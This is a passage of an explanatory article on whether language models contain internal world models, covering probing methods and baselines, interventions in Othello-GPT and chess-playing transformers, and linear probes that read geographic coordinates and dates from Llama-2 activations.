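# World models inside language models, and whether models check what they write against them

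## What is a world model in a language model, and how do researchers look for one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A world model inside it is an internal state that the network uses to produce its output and from which a simple function can read facts about a situation. Researchers disagree about the extent to which language models have such states, but they largely agree on the tools for looking for them.

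A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each guess to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares this to a guessing game that the model plays with itself repeatedly. The training score at this stage depends only on the probability of the actual next token and doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Chatbots go through further training afterwards.

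Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in detail. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second part (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector at that position, the residual stream:

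stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Later layers can still read a fact that an early layer writes into the residual stream, so the stream is a natural place to look for a world model.

### Two explanations of good prediction

Suppose a story says that Anna puts a key in a drawer and then moves it to a box. A language model that completes "the key is now in the" with "box" may have a record of where the key is, or it may have picked the last container mentioned. Adding "She closed the drawer" to the story distinguishes the two, because the last container mentioned is now the drawer but the key is still in the box. The same ambiguity underlies the dispute about language models, which could predict text well by using a huge stock of surface statistics or an internal model of whatever produced the text.

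There is good reason to suspect shortcuts, because some older systems used them. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to judge a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data. Another network seemed able to judge whether one sentence implies another, but it relied on superficial cues such as how many words the two shared. Its performance fell sharply on sentences where those cues did not help.

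High accuracy does not show that a network has a world model. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* to argue that whether a network has a world model depends on what happens inside it, not on how it behaves.

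*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why training for prediction might produce more than shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues define a world model as a recovery of the hidden variables that generated the data, and they assume that networks favour solutions of low complexity. They write all data as strings of +1 and −1, so any function of the data is a sum of products of bits. Their measure of complexity is the function's degree, which is the number of bits in its largest product. They prove that for a single task, computing the answer straight from the data never has a higher total degree than recovering the hidden variables first. With many tasks, the network needs to recover the variables only once, and each task that becomes simpler as a result reduces the total degree. Once these reductions add up to more than d², where d is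 the number of hidden bits, recovering the variables first has the lower total degree. Predicting all kinds of text looks more like many tasks than like one, so the result gives some reason to expect world models in language models. However, it depends on the assumed preference for low degree, and researchers still need to examine actual networks.

### A definition that experiments can test

Li and colleagues explain their definition with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image, X, and a network turns the image into commands for the motors, Y. Now cut the network at some layer and call the activations there Z. The candidate world model, M, is the robot's position on a floor plan. Z contains this model if a simple function g reads from the activations the same position that one would mark on the plan by looking at the room:

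g(activations that the room w produces) = φ(w)

Here φ is the function that simplifies the real room into a point on the plan. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, and a network that fits them loosely may be using a mixture of a world model and rough heuristics.

The function g must be simple. If it could be any function, every network would contain a world model, since researchers could apply an arbitrary function to the activations and call the result M. A very complicated g might also compute the position itself from raw image data that survived in Z. Researchers therefore fix the permitted functions in advance. Usually g must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of activations, and sometimes it may read only one neuron. The function φ must also be simple, which in practice often means that a person can label the answer quickly.

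The definition still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it from the input. This is harder to satisfy than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear representation of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network whose task is to name the mood of a text must represent mood somewhere, so that representation is not emergent. (The term does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A world model is *causal* if its state determines some aspect of the output, so that changing the state changes that aspect predictably. It is causally complete if it determines the whole output, which Li and colleagues think unlikely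 for anything like ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which operate on only some kinds of input.

Their worked example is a recurrent network from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which predates the widespread use of transformers. The network learned to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews, without any sentiment labels. A threshold on just one of its 4,096 units sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. In the definition's terms, W includes the reviewers and their feelings, X is the text, M is the writer's sentiment, and g reads the value of that one unit.

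The unit also affects what the network writes. When Radford and colleagues fixed it at 1, the network generated positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it generated negative ones with an occasional positive sentence. The unit meets the causal condition for one aspect of the output, though it does not determine the next character. It also looks emergent, since the network's task is to predict characters, not sentiment. Whether it counts as learned depends on which functions of the input one allows. No single character reveals a reviewer's sentiment, but a far simpler classifier using short word sequences had already reached 91.87% accuracy on the same film reviews, so much of the sentiment was detectable from simple features of the text. Li and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Donnelly and Roegiest that questioned the unit's role in prediction, but they judge its results unclear.

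In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, "world model" has its own meaning. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a racing agent from separate parts. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, a second predicted the next frame's numbers from the current ones and the agent's action, and a tiny controller chose the actions. The agent averaged 906 points with the predicting network, enough to count as solving the task, and 632 without it. In another game, the controller trained entirely in a simulation generated by the second network, then played the real game. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still describes controllers that train on imagined sequences in this way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that the term now has so many uses that they obscure as much as they clarify.

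In that sense, a world model is a component that engineers build on purpose to predict the results of actions. Li and colleagues' definition concerns a state that nobody designed, and it requires only that the state represent how things are. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, that runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the moving planets) to a full simulator. Li and colleagues place their definition at the level of the map, so evidence that a language model meets it is not evidence that the model can simulate.

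### Probes and their baselines

The function g is what researchers call a probe. To make one, they run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, such as the location of the key in each story, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a small classifier or regression that predicts the answer from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged, and score it on examples that they held back. For categories the score is usually accuracy. For quantities such as a latitude or a year it is usually R²:

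R² = 1 − (the probe's summed squared errors) / (the summed squared errors of always guessing the average)

A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. An R² of 0.9 means that the probe's squared errors add up to a tenth of those from guessing the average.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the probe could have scored in the absence of the thing it supposedly detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which readers cannot call high or low without a comparison. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) shows how misleading a score alone can be. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech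 labels, which the word kept in every sentence. Because the random labels reflect nothing about language, a probe can succeed on this task only by memorising each word's label.

| Linear probe on | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

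A more powerful probe, with one hidden layer of its own, scored 97.3 on the first layer with the real labels and 92.8 with the random ones. If a probe can memorise almost any labelling, its success is very weak evidence about the network, and this is the main argument for linear probes.

The bottom row of the table shows why a random network is needed as well. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights, and a probe on the output scored within 0.3 points of one on ELMo's trained second layer. Training that layer added almost nothing to accuracy, but the selectivity scores suggest it did make a difference, because the probe on the untrained network relied more on the identity of each word. A random network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture without training, and a control task shows how much comes from the probe itself.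 Belinkov adds that control tasks of this type suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

### What an intervention adds

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present. Belinkov reports experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which one property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations, which shows that networks can encode information they don't use.

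Researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing its activations and observing the output. They can add a vector along the direction that the probe found (steering), copy the relevant part of the activations from one input into the run on another (patching), or erase the information and see whether performance drops. In the story of the key, the strongest evidence would be that changing the internal record from "box" to "drawer" makes the model continue as if the key were in the drawer, while a random change of the same size does not.

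Deleting the direction that a probe reads may not erase the information from the network. If a network stores the same value in two coordinates and the probe reads the first, deleting the first disables the probe but leaves the value in the second. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found this kind of redundancy in small models that tracked how deeply brackets were nested. Deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of a transformer's accuracy on the task, yet a new probe, fitted to the altered activations, read the nesting depth as perfectly as before. The drop in accuracy therefore could not show that the model needed the information, and a drop near zero could not show that it didn't. Jiang then deleted direction after direction until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models this removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random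 directions removed less than 3%. Some representations that had seemed unused after the single deletion turned out to be necessary for most of the task accuracy.

A successful intervention must also be interpreted with care. Barez and colleagues warn that changing the activations can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. In a transformer, several layers may also read a fact from the residual stream and write it back, so a change at one layer may fail because a later layer restores the original.

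### Encoding, using and checking

Suppose a model reads the story about the key. To show that it *encodes* the key's location, researchers need a simple probe that can read "box" from the model's activations on stories the probe has not seen. The probe must also do clearly better than it could from a random network or from the words alone. Researchers can test whether the model *uses* the location by changing the encoded location and checking that the model's answer changes to match.

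The claim that the model *checks* its text against its record of the location is stronger still, and neither of those experiments supports it. A model that writes "box" because its record holds "box" has used the record without comparing anything. To show an internal check, an experimenter would need to find activations that depend on whether a candidate sentence agrees with the record, and show that a disagreement changes what the model writes, for instance by making it withdraw "the key is in the drawer". Even a reliable internal check would miss an error in the record itself. Catching that error requires an outside check against something beyond the model, such as the text of the story or the box itself.

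## Do models trained only on game moves represent the board?

Board games are unusually well suited to the tests for encoding and use. A short program can work out the true position after any sequence of moves, so researchers always know what a probe should find. They also know which moves become legal when a piece changes, so they know how a successful intervention should change the output. Small transformers trained only on lists of moves do represent the board, and there is good evidence that some of them use it to choose their moves. However, they compute it piecemeal, and a hostile opponent can push chess-playing models into making illegal moves.

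### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. The list of moves therefore shows which tiles are occupied, but you have to follow the captures to know which player holds each tile.

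Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile that a player can fill. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The rate was 5.17% for a copy trained on a much smaller set of championship games.

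Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues still tested whether their network relied on memorisation. Every game opens with one of four moves. They removed all the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data and trained the network again. When tested on sequences it had never seen, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Some boards in the removed games can also arise from other openings, but the network's input contains only moves, so it can't have recalled its answers from a stored list of sequences.

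Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, and their error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer.

Training made the board recoverable. The probe alone can't account for the low error, because the same kind of probe got about 26% of tiles wrong on the random network, hardly better than a linear probe.

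### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues changed this board to find out whether the network uses it. Suppose it is Black's turn. E5 is black, E6 is white and E7 is empty, so Black may play E7 and trap the disc on E6. F6 is also white, while D6 and G6 are empty. Black may not play G6, because there is no black disc at the other end of the white discs on F6 and E6. If E6 were black instead, E7 would become illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line. G6 would become legal, because it would trap the disc on F6 between E6 and G6.

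The intervention produces this imaginary board inside the network and leaves the list of moves alone:

1. Run the network on the moves so far, up to the fourth layer, and let the probe read the board from the activations at the latest move.
2. Nudge those activations until the probe reads E6 as black. Each nudge is x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x, where x is the activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step.
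3. Let the next layer compute its result, then make the same correction there, and continue to the last layer, so that no later layer restores the original disc.
4. Count the legal moves on the altered board, take that many of the network's top predictions, and add up the wrong inclusions and the omissions.

Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions with the edit averaged 0.12 errors per position when scored against the altered boards, compared with 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Memorised links between sequences and replies would not easily explain the second set of results, since no training game could have led to those boards.

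The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. The earliest layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and near the last layer too little computation remains for a changed board to affect the moves the network predicts.

Li and colleagues also altered each tile in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other tiles mattered too, which makes sense if strong players consider the whole position when choosing a move.

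### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same network recovered the board state almost perfectly.

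| Method | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each tile's most common state at that point in the game | – | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. For an occupied tile, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

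c = m × t

If a network stores m along some direction, a weighted sum of its activations can easily recover m. But colour is the product of m and t, which no weighted sum of the two can equal. A linear probe for colour would need a positive weight on m on Black's turns and a negative one on White's, and these cancel over a whole game. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probes succeeded with the original labels.

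The relative code also suits the task. When the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network can apply the same weights on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and black and white are a good example, since they seem the obvious categories only to someone looking at the board. A linear probe may score low because the information is missing or because the researcher looked for it in the wrong form. A researcher who tries enough labellings may also find one that fits by luck, which is a reason to insist on interventions.

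Nanda and colleagues intervened by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a tile to the residual stream at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Othello-GPT therefore fits the definition of a causal world model well, because a linear function can read the board from the model's activations, and changing the represented board changes the moves as the rules predict. The board also seems to be learned in the definition's sense, because who holds each occupied tile is not a linear function of the list of moves, although which tiles are empty is.

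### Is the board just a bag of local rules?

A transformer can't track a long game as a person would, by updating one board after each move, because each layer can use only the results of earlier layers at previous moves. If the network finishes its board for move 20 at layer 6, move 21 can use that board only from layer 7, too late to help build the next board by layer 6. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the network has to reconstruct the position mostly from scratch at each move, doing much of the work in parallel.

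Part of this reconstruction is easy. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy forward which tiles the players have used, and a probe can then tell empty tiles from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Working out who holds each tile takes more layers, and the main objection to calling the result a world model concerns this step.

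jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network works out ownership from many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule that they found goes roughly as follows: if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc placed on the edge tends to capture the line running inwards. When it is wrong, later layers usually correct it, though the network takes longer to settle on the right owner. The estimated ownership of a tile often rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if fallible rules were adding up and cancelling out. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

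The objection is compatible with the probe and intervention results. It is about how Othello-GPT gets from the moves to the board, and from the board to the legal moves. The probes and interventions test the board state in between, which can be accurate and useful even if the network assembles it from hundreds of rough rules. Indeed, jylin04 and colleagues used the "mine" and "yours" probes to follow the board through the layers.

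The word "heuristics" also fits the rules for ownership, which are only usually right, better than it fits the computation of legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and a complete list of them would be the rule for legal moves, written out case by case. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). One commenter on the post observed that an ordinary program for checking moves also runs as a long series of local checks.

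That difference matters in unusual positions, where the local rules may fail together. jylin04 and colleagues suggest that such cases could explain Othello-GPT's remaining illegal moves, but they had not tested this. The network may also use shortcuts that bypass part of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the network's internal board in these later positions still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit, so the shortcuts seem to operate alongside the board. The local-rules finding doesn't refute the world model, but it weakens the case that the network has learned a compact rulebook that it will apply correctly to every position.

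Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, suggest why models represent some parts of the board better than others. At any moment, some tiles have no effect on which moves are legal next, so representing them doesn't directly help the network predict the next move. Training can still produce these representations indirectly. Later positions in the move sequence may attend back to the information, and the same weights process every position, so a feature that is useful at one move tends to appear at others.

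Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each of these influences contributed as an Othello model learned. For tiles that did not affect the next move, the 95% interval for the direct contribution included zero (−4.69 to 2.74), while the intervals for both indirect contributions were entirely positive. The combined contribution was between 4.42 and 10.07 for these tiles and between 12.14 and 19.05 for tiles that did affect the next move. Probes accordingly read the irrelevant tiles less well, which fits reports that Othello models distinguish poorly between boards with the same legal next moves.

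### Seven models, and one model with two sets of rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Training them on ordinary text first often made them worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

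Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. Their method learns a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, without information about which activations came from the same position. The accuracy figure is the average cosine similarity after mapping, not the share of tiles that a probe gets right. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In their comparison of model pairs, the unsupervised scores ran from 72.6% to 97.2%.

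These scores compare models with each other, not with the board. Two models could agree closely because they had learned the same statistics about moves, or even the same mistakes. The highest score was between BART and Mistral, but Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games for these comparisons, and at that stage BART made illegal moves 31.7% of the time and Mistral 34.4%. The similarity is evidence that different networks converge on similar representations, but it is weaker evidence about the board than a good probe with an intervention.

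A better test of whether the board is more than a summary of the moves is to make the same moves lead to different boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on equal mixtures of standard Othello and variants of it. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. If Black traps three white discs, standard Othello turns all three black, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle one white. Until a move occurs that only one game allows, the network can't know which game it is watching. Its best prediction is a weighted mixture:

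P(move) = P(standard | moves so far) × P(move | standard board) + P(NoMidFlip | moves so far) × P(move | NoMidFlip board)

The networks shared board representations between the two games rather than building a separate one for each. Directions that a probe found in one game could change how a network represented discs in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions. A tile's representation differed between the games mainly where their rules were likely to disagree about the tile. By the last layer, the probability of disagreement accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the representations differed.

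Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a small set of components in layers 4 and 5. They tested sequences that could still have come from either game and measured the probability given to moves that only one game allowed. Standard Othello's moves normally received 48% of that probability. Pushing the components in one direction raised the share to 68%, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1%.

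Whether the network represents two boards seems to depend on how often predicting moves requires both. DelFlank, a variant that differs more from standard Othello, removes trapped discs and lets players move next to any disc of their own. Random DelFlank games almost always break standard Othello's rules within about ten moves. On the rare longer sequences that both games allow, a probe recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, so the network was largely representing these sequences as standard Othello.

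Chawla and colleagues also kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the move tokens, so that the same move had a different name in each version. The board directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for rotated random directions. Rotating the activations from one version also let the network predict moves in the other almost perfectly, at every layer except the last. So the structure of the board code depends more on the game than on the names of the moves. These results come from one small architecture and pairs of artificial games, so it is unclear how a model would handle the many overlapping rule systems in ordinary text.

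### Chess, and opponents that look for mistakes

Li and colleagues' model trained on championship Othello games represented the board less well than their model trained on random games, which cover the possible positions very broadly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model had seen too few games. Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, written as text and predicted one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

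Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on a random network. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations. Without this edit, only 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit was less clean than in Othello, and it blurred the model's record of other pawns.

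The chess models also represented player skill. A probe could separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network. Adding a "high skill" direction to the model's activations had little effect in normal games, but after 20 random opening moves it raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the Stockfish chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that random openings resemble the play of poor players, so the model, which was trained to continue the game it is given, predicts more poor moves even when it could play better. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to poker, where nonlinear probes identified the rank of a hand with about 98% accuracy. Without interventions, this shows only that the model encodes the rank, not that it uses it.

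Human games are an easier test of a chess model than random legal games, because they keep returning to familiar kinds of position. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained several kinds of network to output the exact board after every move. On new human games, the differences in performance between designs had largely disappeared by about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, the designs still performed differently at the largest size tested, about 40 million parameters.

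Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for move sequences that would cause mistakes. They trained 24 chess models, varying the set of games and the training objective. An adversary played White and chose whichever legal move made the model assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. The adversary won if the model's top choice was illegal at any point in the game. None of the models was sound, meaning that legal play could lead each of them to make an illegal move.

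The models trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but the adversary beat a model trained on 10 million random games 97.2% of the time. Although a single illegal move loses the game, this explains only a little of the gap. If errors were independent, a model that made legal moves 99.75% of the time would lose about 17% of games in which it made 75 moves. Some models also suddenly became unreliable once a game passed the 150-move limit of their training data, which suggests that they relied on the length of the sequence as well as the position.

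A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, losing to the same adversary between 38% and 39% of the time. When Balogh and Jelasity started its games with 60 random moves, 30 for each player, it lost 86.4% of the time. Their explanation is that a model trained on human play tends to choose sensible moves, which bring the game back towards positions like those it was trained on.

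Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that, in most of their models, the board extracted by a probe plays no causal role in choosing moves. An adversary that tried to confuse the probe did worse than random play against every model trained on random games. When it did force an illegal move from a model trained on one of the larger datasets, that move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases.

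This seems to conflict with Karvonen's interventions, but the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the model has almost finished choosing its move. In Karvonen's models the board was easiest to read at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16, and in Othello-GPT edits confined to the deepest layers came too late to work. The last layer may still hold a board that the model used earlier but no longer uses. Whether or not that is the explanation, these models often made an illegal move while their own activations held enough information to show that it was illegal, and no check against that information prevented the mistake.

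## Do models trained on ordinary text represent places and dates?

When a language model trained on ordinary text processes the name of a place or person, simple probes can read rough coordinates or dates from its activations. Names, like board games, suit this research because anyone can look up the right answer. But names raise a problem that Othello moves don't, because the words around a name can reveal a lot about it. Text about Oslo often mentions Norway and fjords, so a count of the words that appear near "Oslo" is already a good clue to where it is. The main dispute is whether the probes have found a map and a timeline, or mostly a record of the country and century that each name belongs to.

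### Reading coordinates from a name

The first studies looked at simpler concepts. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues reported that language models' representations of colour words partly reflected how people perceive the colours. Also in 2021, Patel and Pavlick tested whether a few examples in a prompt could teach a model to link direction words to positions in a simple grid. Large models generalised well from the examples, according to the review of earlier work in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026).

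Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract an actual map of the world. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates and ran each name through a language model, usually one of Meta's Llama-2 models. They recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, where the network has processed the whole name. Then they fitted a linear probe by choosing the weights W that minimise

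‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds its true coordinates or date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The table gives R² on names held out of the probe's training, using activations from a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
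|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover most of the information.

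Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text around the names. Adding "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy, so the network seems to compute a rough location even when the prompt contains no question about it. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals made the probes noticeably less accurate. For headlines, the probe was more accurate when it read the activations at a full stop added after the headline, which suggests that the network collects information about a sentence there.

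Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model represents location in the same way for different types of place, such as cities and lakes, and release dates in the same way for different types of work. They left one type out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on that type. For each place or work, they measured the share of the probe's other predictions that fell closer to the true location or date than its prediction for that item. This share is 0 for a perfect probe and about 0.5 for random guesses. In Llama-2-70B, leaving out the type raised it only from 0.11 to 0.15 for places worldwide, but from 0.16 to 0.27 for songs, films and books. The model therefore represents location in largely the same way across types of place, but its representation of release dates varies more across types of work.

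### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the most important objection to their own result. Suppose that a network records which country a place is in and nothing else about its location. A linear probe could still compute

latitude = sum over all countries of (average latitude of the country × 1 if the place is in it, 0 if not)

This would put every place at the average position of its country. The network would contain no geometry, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates in its own training data.

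R² hardly penalises such a map. Take four cities with rounded latitudes: Oslo at 60°, Tromsø at 70°, Nairobi at −1° and Mombasa at −4°. Guessing the overall average of 31.25° for all four gives squared errors that add up to about 4,611. Guessing each country's average, which is 65° for Norway and −2.5° for Kenya, reduces the total to 54.5. So

R² = 1 − 54.5/4,611 ≈ 0.99

Tromsø is over 1,000 km further north than Oslo, yet a nearly perfect score is compatible with putting them at the same latitude.

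The same holds for the real data. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gave each of Gurnee and Tegmark's places the average position of its country and got an R² of 0.96, higher than the 0.91 from Llama-2-70B's activations. Nearly all the variation in latitude and longitude lies between countries. For dates, guessing the average year of death for each historical figure's century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the data cover almost 3,000 years.

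Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe had only memorised the positions of countries by leaving a whole country out of its training data. A probe that had only memorised positions would have none for the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predicted positions that were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. In Llama-2-70B, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out, which is much worse but still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as only weak evidence for a map, because a network that records broader categories, such as whether a country is Arabic-speaking or Scandinavian, could let the probe place the missing country near similar ones in its training data.

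On places in the United States, the probes scored an R² of 0.80 to 0.86, while predicting the country's average location for every place would score 0. The network must therefore encode something finer than the country. It could be just the state, in which case the probes could be predicting each state's average location. Any map in Llama-2 is much less accurate within a single city. In New York City, the probes do badly even on ordinary test places, and they are close to chance on boroughs left out of their training.

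### The same probe without a language model

A static word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz used these vectors to test how much of the probes' success requires a language model. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so "Caspian Sea" became the midpoint between "Caspian" and "Sea". He then fitted the same kind of linear probe to the same places and historical figures, split into the same training and test names.

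The averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, depending on which set of embeddings he used. But many names are ambiguous, and averaging gives London in Ontario nearly the same vector as London in England. Barenholtz also tested vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. An article's vector depends on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with, so the two Londons have different vectors. The table compares the representations on the names that have an article vector. The correlations measure how well each probe orders places within a country, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no order.

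| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries | R² (year of death) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
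| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

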